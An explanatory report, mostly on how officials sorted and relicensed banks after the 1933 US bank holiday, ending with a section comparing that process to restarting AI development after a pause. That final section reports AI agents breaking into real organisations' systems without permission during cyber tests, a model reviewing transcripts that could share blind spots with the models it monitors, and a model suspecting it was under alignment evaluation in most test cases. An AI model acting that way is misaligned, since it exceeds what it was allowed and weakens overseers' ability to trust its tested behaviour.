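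Banks in counties with more farms were more likely to reopen. The economists note that farmers relied on local banks to finance their crops, which fits the officials' aim of giving every community a bank.

### How many licensed banks failed

*Banking 1929-1941*, an encyclopedia article, lists 3,891 bank suspensions in 1933, far more than in any other year of the Depression. Most of these were banks that did not receive a licence after the holiday, but histories often present the year's failures in a way that makes the sorting look disastrous.

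The Federal Reserve Bulletin (1937) counts 179 licensed banks that suspended business between 16 March and 31 December 1933, equal to about 1.3 per cent of the 13,579 member and nonmember banks that were fully open by the end of May. Wigmore gives a lower figure of 154 banks, with $126 million in deposits, probably because he starts counting in April.

Even fewer banks failed in the following years. *Banking 1929-1941* lists 44 suspensions in 1934, 34 in 1935 and 43 in 1936, and all but six of these banks were nonmembers. With the 179 from 1933, that makes 300, or about 2 per cent of the banks that were fully open in May 1933, though a few of the 300 may have received their licences after May. By comparison, Silber gives an average of 1,699 suspensions a year from 1930 to 1932.

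If officials had licensed many hopeless banks, there would probably have been a burst of failures soon after the reopening, and there was a small one. By 31 May, 91 reopened banks had closed or restricted withdrawals, about eight a week. If that count is comparable with the later total of 179, the rate fell to about three a week for the rest of the year. The banks that failed early are the most likely to have been licensed by mistake, because little had happened since March to ruin a bank that was sound then.

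Dighe reports that Arthur Ballantine, who had helped plan the reopening, acknowledged that some reopened banks needed more capital but said that very few needed a conservator. Ballantine had a reason to defend the result, but the small number of closures supports his claim.

### The examinations before deposit insurance

The examinations that nonmember banks had to pass for deposit insurance in late 1933 were the closest thing to an independent review of the states' March licences. They are less useful for judging the Treasury's licensing decisions, because licensed member banks received insurance automatically.

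All but about 1 per cent of banks joined the FDIC in 1934, but this does not show that unsound banks were very rare, because the standard for admission was not demanding. The FDIC's annual report for 1934 has a section on re-examining "insured commercial banks with inadequate capital", so it had insured some banks that did not have enough capital. Another section covers admitting banks with restricted deposits.

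Jesse Jones put the number of banks still too weak for insurance in mid-December at more than 2,000, a figure that is unconfirmed. That would be about 14 per cent of all banks. If nearly all of them were nonmembers, they would be almost a quarter of the nonmember banks that needed an examination. But some of the 2,000 may never have had a full licence.

According to Dighe, Jones told a meeting of government and financial officials in October that the banks needed $1.2 billion of new capital to be solvent enough for insurance. The RFC eventually invested close to that amount. But a bank that needs capital is not necessarily insolvent, since insurers and supervisors want a bank's assets to exceed its debts by some margin. Jones was also still trying to persuade reluctant bankers to sell stock to the RFC.

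Even with these doubts, the examinations suggest many more weak banks than the failures do. Bond prices had risen since March, so a bank that was still too weak in December had probably been weak when it reopened, unless its loans had since gone bad. If Jones was even roughly right, officials had licensed many banks that could not have passed a careful examination, and most of those banks survived anyway.

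### Why survival does not prove a bank was sound

Few licensed banks failed, partly because a licence itself improved a bank's chances. Customers brought their money back. Wigmore reports that demand deposits at the larger member banks that reported weekly rose from $9.5 billion on 8 March to $11 billion by 17 May. The new deposits let a bank pay other customers without selling bonds or calling in loans at a loss, though they did not make it solvent.

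Reserve Bank loans, RFC capital and, from 1934, deposit insurance protected weak banks and strong ones alike.

Rising prices helped even banks that received no new money. From April, the government let the dollar fall against gold and foreign currencies, which encouraged people to expect higher prices. By July, according to Wigmore, A-rated corporate bonds had risen by $20 to $30 per $100 of face value. Suppose the hypothetical bank's bonds were A-rated corporate bonds with a face value of $300,000.

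| | March | After a $20 rise | After a $30 rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Bonds at market price | $220,000 | $280,000 | $310,000 |
| Loans, less expected losses | $560,000 | $560,000 | $560,000 |
| Total assets | $880,000 | $940,000 | $970,000 |
| Deposits | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Capital | −$20,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

At market prices, this bank was insolvent in March and solvent by July, without new shareholders or any sacrifice by its depositors. It recovered because monetary policy changed, which no one could have predicted from an examination report. An official who had licensed the bank by valuing its bonds at cost would have seemed to judge it well only because of that change.

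Being refused a license could itself weaken a bank. Its customers could not use most of their money, and some took their new business elsewhere. A conservator's expenses came out of the bank's assets. Local borrowers who could not renew their loans might default. A refused bank that ended in receivership a year later had therefore not necessarily been insolvent in March 1933.

Whether banks later survived or failed does not by itself show how accurately officials sorted them, because a license could help a bank survive. If officials had tossed a coin to decide which of two identical banks to license, the licensed bank would have received deposits, credit and perhaps RFC capital, while the other would have spent months closed. If the first had then survived and the second had failed, a historian looking only at the outcomes would have concluded that the officials had sorted the banks correctly.

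Banks' accounts from before the holiday are more reliable evidence of how accurate the sorting was than their survival afterwards, because the licence could not have affected the accounts. They show that officials favoured banks with more cash and capital, but their choices followed the published accounts only loosely.

Some outcomes are still evidence of how accurate the sorting was. A licensed bank that failed within weeks, despite all this help, was probably unsound when it opened. It is also useful to know whether a bank that officials had held back later reopened and paid its depositors in full. Dighe writes that only 303 of the 1,417 member banks still closed on 16 March ended in receivership or liquidation. (The 1,417 are probably all national banks.) Most of the others reopened after raising capital or under a new charter. Many of them had therefore needed repair, so officials may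 have been right to hold them back even though the banks could be saved.

### What the officials admitted

Two of the people involved later said that officials had made mistakes. Jones wrote in his memoir, as quoted by Jaremski and colleagues, that "a great many unsound banks were allowed to resume business". He added that after prices fell, one man's guess about the value of a bank's assets was as good or as bad as another's. Jones headed the agency that supplied the missing capital, so his later work looked more impressive the worse the banks had been in March. But his comment about guessing fits the poor information officials had.

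Walter Wyatt of the Federal Reserve Board recalled that officials later found many banks to be in better condition than they had thought and some to be much worse. He said that some insolvent banks had opened and that the authorities had to restore them to solvency. His remarks, which Dighe quotes, are especially useful as evidence that officials had underrated some banks, since failure statistics cannot show this. Wyatt had helped write the emergency law and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its flaws, but he gave no figures and was speaking about forty years later.

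### The historians' dispute

Several historians and economists doubt that the government really screened the banks. Robert Fuller, quoted by Dighe, calls the process "a grand charade of 'examinations'". Silber and the economic historian Barry Eichengreen are also sceptical. Silber credits the implicit guarantee of deposits for the calm that followed.

The best evidence from the time, given in Wigmore, comes from officers of the New York Reserve Bank, who had to review the banks in their district. They wrote that it was "not humanly possible" to accurately appraise a group of New York banks with about $1 billion in deposits, because the banks' future depended almost entirely on the future of business. Besides opening bad banks, they feared closing sound ones, because a bank could be condemned without a hearing, on the word of people who might not know about recent developments.

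These complaints are strong evidence that the review was imprecise, but weaker evidence that it was worthless, because the officers had reasons to stress the difficulty. Their bank was asking the government to cover its losses on loans to reopened banks, and if a licensed bank failed, they would want to have warned that it might.

Conti-Brown and Vanatta reply that the critics look only at the days after the Emergency Banking Act. Officials drew on years of examinations and correspondence, so they did not have to investigate thousands of banks from scratch. This is a good answer for banks that were clearly strong or clearly weak, but officials could not settle borderline cases from old reports, because those cases depended on current bond prices and on how the Depression would affect borrowers.

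An essay from the Cato Institute takes a position between these two. It agrees that the assessments were perfunctory but argues that they mostly confirmed what regulators and well-informed depositors already knew. According to the essay, the banks that opened in the first week had never been in danger, and their customers had withdrawn money because they feared the state would close the banks or the dollar would lose value.

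The leading New York banks fit this account best. By Wigmore's figures, they had $5.7 billion in cash, securities and easily collected loans when the holiday began, against $5.8 billion of demand deposits and borrowings from the Federal Reserve. Officials did not need a new examination to decide that such banks could open. But National City and Chase later cut the stated value of their common stock by a combined $94.5 million, so they may have had substantial losses to absorb.

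The claim that everyone already knew which banks were safe is too strong for the reopened banks as a whole. Officials had argued for hours over Bank of America, for example. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the RFC later putting capital into thousands of the reopened banks.

Elmus Wicker, a historian of the Depression's banking panics, has more faith in the officials' judgement. According to Dighe, he largely accepts their decisions and says they "fully revealed" the extent of insolvency. He puts about 1,000 banks, or 5 per cent, in the insolvent group and another 45 per cent in a partly solvent group that needed conservators. But the Federal Reserve Bulletin later counted 2,122 unlicensed banks that went into liquidation or receivership between March 1933 and the end of 1935. Some may have become insolvent while closed, and others may have been solvent banks that wound themselves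 up. Still, the March sorting seems to have given only a rough count of the banks that could not be saved.

Dighe accepts that the review was badly flawed but thinks it played a key part in restoring confidence. His argument does not require the sorting to have been very accurate, because the review could calm depositors as long as they believed in it and few large banks failed.

Much of the dispute is about why the panic ended. Silber and Wigmore mainly argue that a guarantee or the controls on gold, rather than the review, calmed depositors. That could be true even if officials sorted the banks well. Dighe argues that the review restored confidence, which it could have done despite being full of mistakes.

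The evidence suggests that officials did better than chance, especially with banks whose condition was already clear, but that many banks they licensed were sound only if their assets were valued generously or with the help that came later. Nobody has reliable figures for how many sound banks they held back.

### The comparison with the 2009 stress tests

In April 2010 Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke compared the 1933 review with the US stress tests of 2009, which covered 19 of the country's largest financial institutions. In a stress test, supervisors estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital. According to Dighe, Bernanke said that both exercises had helped restore confidence.

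Timothy Geithner, the Treasury Secretary in 2009, wrote that that year's bank stress tests were meant to help markets tell viable banks that were short of cash from weak ones that were essentially insolvent. Jaremski and colleagues, who quote him, see the same aim in the 1933 bank holiday. In both crises, supervisors had to value assets with no reliable market price, such as farm mortgages in 1933 and complex mortgage securities in 2009.

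But the 2009 stress tests were very different from the 1933 screening. The 2009 examiners had far more time and data for 19 institutions than officials in 1933 had for thousands of banks. The examiners assessed how a bank would cope with a future recession, whereas the 1933 officials assessed whether it was solvent at the time. The results of the 2009 tests were public, unlike the Treasury's grades in 1933.

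Weak banks also faced much harsher consequences in 1933. A bank that did badly then stayed shut, and its customers could lose the use of their money for months, whereas one that did badly in 2009 stayed open while it raised capital. Smaller depositors in 2009 had federal insurance throughout.

Neither episode shows clearly how accurate the supervisors were, because support contributed to the survival of both the banks licensed in 1933 and the 19 institutions tested in 2009, which were already receiving government help.

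## What happened to banks licensed late or never

Of the 16,790 commercial banks in business when the holiday began, 4,997 had not fully reopened by the end of March 1933. About a third of these were letting customers withdraw some of their money, and the rest were shut. Some reopened in early April, and others took more than a year. Roughly two in five went into liquidation or receivership.

### How many came back

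| Date in 1933 | Member banks without a licence | Nonmember banks closed or restricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | 1,256 | 2,959 | 4,215 |
| 31 May | 1,163 | 2,245 | 3,408 |
| 28 June | 1,104 | 2,016 | 3,120 |
| 31 December | 512 | About 1,400 | About 1,900 |

The 4,215 banks still closed or restricted on 12 April held nearly $4 billion in deposits. Subtracting the Federal Reserve Board's count of 2,959 nonmember banks leaves 1,256 member banks, which fits between the Board's member bank counts of 1,307 on 29 March and 1,163 on 31 May. The June figures come from Jaremski and colleagues.

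The Board stopped counting a bank as unlicensed once it went into liquidation or receivership, so the total could fall without any bank reopening. In these figures, deposits at unlicensed member banks fell from about $2.6 billion on 12 April to $1.86 billion on 31 May, although the number of banks fell by only 93. Much of the drop in deposits probably came from the huge First National Bank of Detroit, which went into receivership on 11 May.

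About 22 member banks a week left the unlicensed group in the second half of the year, up from 14 a week between April and June. By then conservators had had time to draw up plans, and the RFC was starting to supply large amounts of capital.

The annual report of the Comptroller of the Currency (1940) counts 14,624 fully open banks of all kinds, including savings banks, at the end of June 1933 and 15,894 a year later. The total rose by only 159 the following year. These counts include new banks and leave out banks that merged or failed, but they suggest that most banks that were going to reopen had done so by the summer of 1934.

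By the *Federal Reserve Bulletin*'s count, 2,122 (42 per cent) of the banks that were not fully open at the end of March 1933 had gone into liquidation or receivership by the end of 1935.

The share seems to have been much lower for national banks, at 21 per cent (303 of 1,417) in Dighe's figures. The 1,417 almost certainly covers only national banks, because the Comptroller's reports tracked the final outcome of national banks that had no licence on 16 March, the date Dighe uses.

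National banks may really have done better, since they had the conservatorship law and were on average stronger than nonmember banks. But the two counts may also use different definitions of failure. If a newly chartered bank took over a closed bank's good assets, one official could record a successful reorganisation and another a liquidation of the old bank, and depositors could lose money however it was recorded.

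### What depositors got back

The Comptroller's report for the year to October 1939 gives detailed results for failed national banks and a few District of Columbia banks he also supervised. It covers all receiverships, so it mixes banks that failed before the holiday with banks that never reopened after it. Very few of the cases are later failures, because only 17 national banks had failed since the holiday.

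| | Receiverships closed during the year | Receiverships still open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 159 | 367 |
| Average paid to depositors and other creditors | 76.1% | 71.7% so far |
| Banks that had paid 100% or more | 26 | 24 |
| Collected from assets | $114.4 million | $1,227.2 million |
| Collected from shareholders | $10.8 million | $76.6 million |
| Paid out earlier by conservators | $16.0 million | $158.2 million |
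| Cost of liquidation, as a share of money collected | 7.3% | 5.5% |

The table includes payments by conservators, whose office did not exist before March 1933, so many of the banks in it must have been closed by the holiday. The payments also show that some depositors got part of their money before a receiver took over.

A family with $500 in a bank that paid the average 76.1 per cent would have recovered about $380. The 159 receiverships lasted six years and five months on average, though receivers paid depositors in instalments during that time. If the family received three equal payments after one, three and six years, and could have earned 3 per cent a year elsewhere, those payments would have been worth about $345 on the day the bank closed.

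Ordinary depositors probably recovered less than the average, because the average includes creditors who held collateral or had a legal right to be paid first. According to the newspaper article *Defunct Bank Receiverships Are Concluded*, the Comptroller announced in the mid-1930s that creditors as a whole had received 72.7 per cent of what they were owed in 161 completed liquidations, but unsecured depositors had received only 60.1 per cent. Many of these banks must have failed before the holiday, because their liquidations had finished so early.

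The gap appears smaller in the 1939 accounts. If the 76.1 per cent covers all creditors, and those with collateral or priority were paid in full, the others got about 68 cents on the dollar.

The 367 banks still in receivership were mostly the larger ones, whose receivers had to deal with lawsuits, trust departments and a lot of real estate. Waiting for better prices could increase what a receiver collected, but it also added to the cost. In the year to October 1939, liquidation costs were 11.3 per cent of the money collected, about twice the share for these 367 banks over the whole period since they failed.

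### What shareholders had to pay

Because of double liability, someone who had lost stock with a face value of $2,000 in a failed national bank might then receive a bill from the receiver for another $2,000. At the 526 banks in the table, receivers collected $87 million this way, or about 5 per cent of all the money they raised. They returned only about $300,000 to shareholders.

Shareholders could be billed years later. In two cases during the year to October 1939, the Comptroller appointed receivers for banks that had not recently failed, either to collect what shareholders owed for earlier shortfalls or to finish a liquidation the bank had begun itself.

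The $87 million is what shareholders paid, probably well below what receivers demanded, because many shareholders had lost money elsewhere in the Depression. The money collected still increased what depositors recovered. If a bank owed $1,000,000 and its assets brought in $700,000, collecting $50,000 from shareholders would raise the recovery from 70 to 75 cents on the dollar, before expenses.

These payments also make recovery rates an imperfect measure of whether a bank had been solvent. A bank whose assets were worth 95 per cent of its debts was insolvent, but it could still repay its depositors in full if shareholders made up the difference.

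### The two Detroit banks

The most important banks that never reopened were in Detroit, where the chain of closures had begun. The First National Bank had grown through mergers and had absorbed the Peoples Wayne County Bank at the end of 1931. It belonged to a holding company, the Detroit Bankers Company. The smaller Guardian National Bank of Commerce belonged to another holding company, the Guardian Detroit Union Group.

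According to Awalt, the Detroit banks were still losing $2.5 million to $3 million a week in January 1933 to the run that had used up the First National's liquid assets. Henry Ford then threatened to withdraw his deposits, which persuaded Awalt not to let the two banks open in February.

Later in February, newspapers reported plans to reorganise both banks and release half of their deposits at once. On 9 March, Senator James Couzens of Michigan told the Senate's banking committee that the Emergency Banking Act would not necessarily help his state. The Act's lending powers could have helped if the banks had mainly been short of cash, but more cash could not repair a bank whose loans were bad, and many borrowers in Detroit depended on a car industry that was selling very few cars.

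SPMC's *U.S. National Bank Lookup*, a database for collectors of old banknotes, records that the First National got a conservator on 13 March, the day licensed banks in the Reserve Bank cities reopened. It went into receivership eight weeks later. Most national banks that missed the first round of licensing were still waiting in May for their plans to take shape, so officials gave up on reopening this one relatively early.

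By then Detroit had a new bank, the National Bank of Detroit. General Motors and the RFC each supplied half the capital. The new bank held none of the old banks' loans, so its customers did not have to wait while those loans were valued.

Awalt recalls that the new bank and the RFC also made it possible to release "a large percentage" of the frozen deposits. RFC loans let the people running a closed bank pay depositors before selling its assets. For example, if a receiver owed depositors $1,000,000 and expected to collect $700,000 over six years, a $400,000 RFC loan would let him pay 40 cents on the dollar immediately. He would repay the loan as the money came in. At 4 per cent interest, borrowing that sum for two years would cost $32,000, or about 3 cents per dollar of deposits.

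According to a newspaper report of 13 February 1934, a year after Michigan closed its banks, 136,000 Guardian National depositors with $1,000 or less would be paid in full. *First & Old Detroit National Bank (Detroit, MI)*, an entry in an online database of bank failures, reprints the report. Another report in the same entry attributes the collapse partly to the government's failure to provide RFC aid.

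Shareholders did badly. The Michigan Supreme Court case *Detroit Trust Co. v. Furbeck* concerned the estate of Frank Croul, which held stock in the Detroit Bankers Company. Its executors owed $73,792.80 plus interest because of a charge on the company's stockholders. The estate was liable even though Croul had invested in the holding company rather than directly in the First National. By the time a co-trustee left in March 1934, the trust Croul had set up had paid out almost everything except the Detroit Bankers shares.

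Full payment of small accounts is good evidence that the Guardian National had substantial assets, but it does not show that the bank was solvent in March 1933. Paying 136,000 people up to $1,000 each would have cost at most $136 million, and probably far less, since many accounts must have held well under $1,000. The payments also did not settle how much the larger depositors would lose.

The case for closing the First National is stronger, because it had almost no liquid assets left. A receiver could charge shareholders only to cover a shortfall, so the bill to the Croul estate also suggests that the Comptroller did not expect the bank's assets to cover its debts.

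A new bank was probably the safer choice even if the old ones were close to solvency, because a second failure of the First National could have discredited the whole reopening. As a result, depositors had to wait for their money.

Smaller banks nearby had no such arrangement, and some of their depositors lost a good deal. At the First National Bank of St. Clair Shores, outside Detroit, the receiver's last payment brought total repayments to 68.78 per cent of claims, according to the local newspaper report *Closed Shores Bank Pays Dividend*. That payment was $43,345, or 8.78 per cent of claims, which implies creditors were owed about $494,000 and lost about $154,000.

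### How much business late banks lost

Customers do not seem to have believed Roosevelt's assurance that banks reopening later had the same status as those that reopened first, at least when a bank stayed shut into April. Jaremski and colleagues estimate that banks fully reopened in March had 15 per cent more assets in July 1933 than similar banks reopened between April and early July.

They reached this figure by comparing accounts from July 1932 and July 1933 for 13,268 banks. They calculated each bank's change in assets, then estimated how much of that change was associated with a March licence, allowing for differences between states and counties. They did the same for deposits and found a larger gap, of about 20 per cent.

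Among nonmember banks that were fully open by July, those that had opened with restrictions in March had about 5 per cent more assets than those that had stayed completely shut. Those that had opened fully in March had an advantage about three times as large.

Part of the gap surely reflects bank quality, because officials tended to license stronger banks first, so the economists also grouped banks by their capital and cash in 1932. At every level of strength, banks licensed in March kept more of their deposits than those licensed later. Even the late banks that had looked safest in 1932 lost a larger share of their deposits than the early banks that had looked riskiest. This is the best evidence that customers were reacting to the licensing date itself.

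This evidence is not conclusive, because the first set of accounts dates from eight months before the holiday. A bank that lost a quarter of its deposits in February 1933 would have looked healthy in the July 1932 accounts. Officials would have been less likely to license it in March, and its deposits would have fallen sharply between the two sets of accounts even if the delay had caused no withdrawals.

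The economists could follow the gap much longer for national banks, because the Comptroller published accounts every year. They compared each bank with its own earlier size and allowed for trends that differed by Federal Reserve district and by county population.

| March banks compared with banks reopened later in 1933 | End of 1932 | End of 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 6.6% larger | 39.6% larger |
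| Cash as a share of deposits | 2.1 points higher | 6.6 points lower |
| Capital as a share of assets | 1.7 points higher | 3.1 points lower |

The gap in assets lasted until 1940, when the data end. (The economists measure it in logarithms. Converted exactly, the gap at the end of 1933 was nearly 50 per cent.)

By the end of 1933, the banks that opened late had more cash and capital relative to their size than those that opened early, so depositors judging by the usual balance-sheet measures might have preferred the late banks. The early banks had entered the holiday with more protection, but returning deposits made them grow faster than their capital did.

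Some of the 39.6 per cent probably has little to do with customers' opinions. The late group includes banks that didn't reopen until the autumn, and many of these must have written off bad assets and had depositors waive part of their claims. The hypothetical bank reorganised by its depositors wrote off 32 per cent of its assets before any customer could decide whether to trust it.

The economists checked whether new capital for some banks could explain the results and found that it could not. However, that check does not cover the write-offs and waivers that made reorganised banks smaller. The 15 per cent estimate is less open to this objection because it covers only banks that had fully reopened by July, before many reorganisations were complete.

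Both samples also leave out the banks that did worst. A bank still without a licence in July 1933 published no accounts in the directory the economists used, and the longer study includes only banks that survived until 1940. The results therefore describe late-licensed banks that recovered well enough to stay in business.

Jaremski and colleagues argue that the gap lasted because customers had learned something about the banks from their opening dates. They reason that if people had trusted the March banks only because the government backed them, the gap should have disappeared once the late banks had the same backing.

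Habit could also explain the gap. A shopkeeper who moved his account to another bank in March 1933 would have had little reason to move it back in 1936, even if he no longer worried about his old bank. By then deposit insurance had removed most of the risk for small depositors, so lasting fear is a less convincing explanation. By 1940 the gap had narrowed for banks that had ample capital and cash in 1932, but it remained for banks that had been weaker then.

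### Deposits and local recovery

Counties where many banks opened late lost deposits to those where most opened in March. Jaremski and colleagues compared counties within the same state, again allowing for local differences. If one county had 80 per cent of its banks fully open in March and another had 70 per cent, their estimate implies that the first had 6.1 per cent more deposits by the summer of 1933 and 1.8 per cent more in 1941. The difference was still detectable in 1954 but had vanished by 1960.

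The 1933 estimate overstates how much money moved. The directory had no financial figures for banks that were still unlicensed in July, so it left out the deposits frozen in them. A county with several closed banks would appear to have lost that money even if none of its residents had opened an account elsewhere. The 1941 estimate is a better measure of lasting shifts in deposits.

The economists then tested whether the share of a county's banks that reopened in March affected local business. They found no measurable effect between 1933 and 1935 on growth in retail sales, wholesale sales, the value added by factories, or the number of people filing tax returns, who were mostly well off. They also found no measurable effect on growth in retail sales or tax returns up to 1939.

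The evidence is much stronger for retail sales than for manufacturing. The results rule out a difference of more than about 3 per cent in retail sales up to 1935 between a county where every bank opened in March and one where none did. The results for manufacturing are compatible with anything from a loss of 12 per cent to a gain of more than 17 per cent.

Retail sales were the one possible exception, growing more slowly in counties where more banks had opened with restrictions. A county where all the banks opened with restrictions would have had about 6 per cent less growth by 1935 than one where no banks had opened in March. The economists treat this result cautiously because they found no such effect in the other measures.

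They suggest that businesses had other places to borrow. If a bank hesitated to lend to a local firm, the RFC or the Reserve Bank could offer to take part of the loan. Firms that still could not borrow could apply directly to a federal agency. Banks that gained deposits also put much of the money into bonds, so a county with large new deposits did not necessarily have more local lending.

The study is less informative about the harm done in the spring and summer of 1933, because it measures growth from 1933 onwards and sales for that year already include the months when banks were shut. If closed banks cut a county's trade in 1933 and trade then recovered, the recovery would appear as faster growth. The economists acknowledge a similar problem in their appendix, warning that changes in retail sales up to 1933 might partly result from the reopenings.

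### Towns without a bank

A bank's closure mattered most in a town with no other bank. More than half of the banks that Jaremski and colleagues studied (8,739) were the only bank in their town. If these banks reopened at the national rate, about 2,600 towns had no fully open bank at the end of March. The number may have been higher, because banks in one-bank towns were often small and officials favoured larger ones.

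The share of banks fully open by the end of March varied widely by state. It was below 35 per cent in Iowa, Wisconsin and Vermont, compared with more than 95 per cent in Wyoming and Rhode Island. At the end of June, the Chicago Federal Reserve district still had 821 unlicensed nonmember banks, about two-fifths of the national total.

These figures support the Sears, Roebuck president's complaint about rural business, though country banks had been reopening for only three days when he made it. In a town that went without a bank for months, a shop had nowhere to deposit its takings or cash its customers' cheques, and a farmer had to travel to ask for a loan to plant his crop.

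The hardship in these towns is compatible with the lack of a measurable effect on counties. If people in a town without a bank did their banking and shopping ten miles away, the town's shops could lose customers while the county's retail sales hardly changed.

The Federal Reserve Board's annual report for 1933, quoted by Jaremski and colleagues, says recapitalisation went chiefly to "extending essential banking services to communities that lacked such services".

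Many towns probably never got their bank back. The country had about 30,000 banks and 1,200 branches in 1920, according to the Comptroller's report, but only 15,074 banks and 3,607 branches by mid-1939. Most of the decline came before the holiday, and new branches replaced only a small share of the lost banks.

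## Applying the 1933 procedure to restarting AI development after a pause

Roosevelt closed the banks in one night, but some took more than a year to reopen. Governments that paused AI development would also have to decide who could restart, and when. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, cites bank supervision as a precedent for part of his plan to slow AI down. The comparison with 1933 below does not come from him or from any of the other proposals.

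### Proposed conditions for ending a pause

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Its 71,390 signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported developing it. The Statement does not specify who would decide when these conditions were met or how to measure them.

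The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe, has a much more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI published a short, informal version, *Summary*, in May 2026.

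The draft limits training runs, the computations that produce AI models. It bans any run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the most advanced in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. A technical body administers the limits, and any member of an Executive Council can veto that body's decisions. The council's only members at first are the United States and China.

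Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the halt. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

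AI companies' safety policies set capability levels that call for extra precautions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company slowed down in August 2026 because its models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August.

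Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies should slow down enough to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators working inside each company should confirm that they have done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. The White House has asked for less. The accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

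The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has already completed a small restart. During one of its cyber tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them. AISI resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

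| Proposal or pause | Who decides on a restart | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, with a technical body | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored project |
| OpenAI's slowdown | OpenAI | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment |
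| AISI's paused tests | AISI | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests |

### Records from before the halt

In March 1933 officials could sort thousands of banks in days because they already had years of examination reports. AI developers keep comparable records of what their models did in training and testing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that such records are useful but that a search can easily miss something. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. It didn't find a fourth case, from January, until August, after noticing that the first search had left out some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other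 case as serious.

Anthropic was able to discover the January incident months later only because the transcripts had been stored. But Claude did the closer review, so it could have missed further incidents if it shared a blind spot with the models under investigation. The national bank reviews had a similar weakness, since three of the four people recommending a bank relied largely on the same report.

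MIRI's draft would add records of computing power. Each country would have 120 days to register its larger clusters of AI chips and move them to declared sites. Inspectors could use the register to see who was able to train a large model, but they would need other evidence to judge whether a given model was safe.

Inspectors would also need a legal right to see a company's evidence. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The Treasury kept its bank grades secret to prevent runs. In both cases, outsiders had to trust a judgement they could not check.

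A long pause would at least give inspectors time to collect new evidence. Officials in 1933 had to make most of their decisions within a week, but MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so researchers could study them for years.

### A stated test

The test officials used in 1933 set no numerical threshold. MIRI's limit on computation is much clearer, and inspectors could check it, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

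A fixed limit also becomes less strict as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one 81 times larger does today. The draft therefore also restricts research and allows the technical body to change the limit.

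The limit sets what developers may do during the halt, but there is no comparable number for deciding when to end it, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a very capable model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence before anyone tries to write standards.

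Companies can also change a test they wrote themselves, as officials did in 1933 when they loosened theirs within a week. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for AI that automates AI research. A new threshold may be better than the old one, but a company that wants to resume work has an interest in where it sets the threshold.

### How much current tests can show

Anthropic concluded in the same report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate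 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher.

A restart is meant to build more capable models, so the main reason for thinking today's models safe would no longer apply. This is a serious problem for anyone writing restart conditions. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

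A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it thinks its actions have real consequences.

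The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model would have behaved worse elsewhere. It might be equally suspicious during ordinary work, or behave well whatever it suspects. Testers would need to compare its behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it does not, which is hard because it almost always suspects one. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that this kind of awareness may be more common than it believes.

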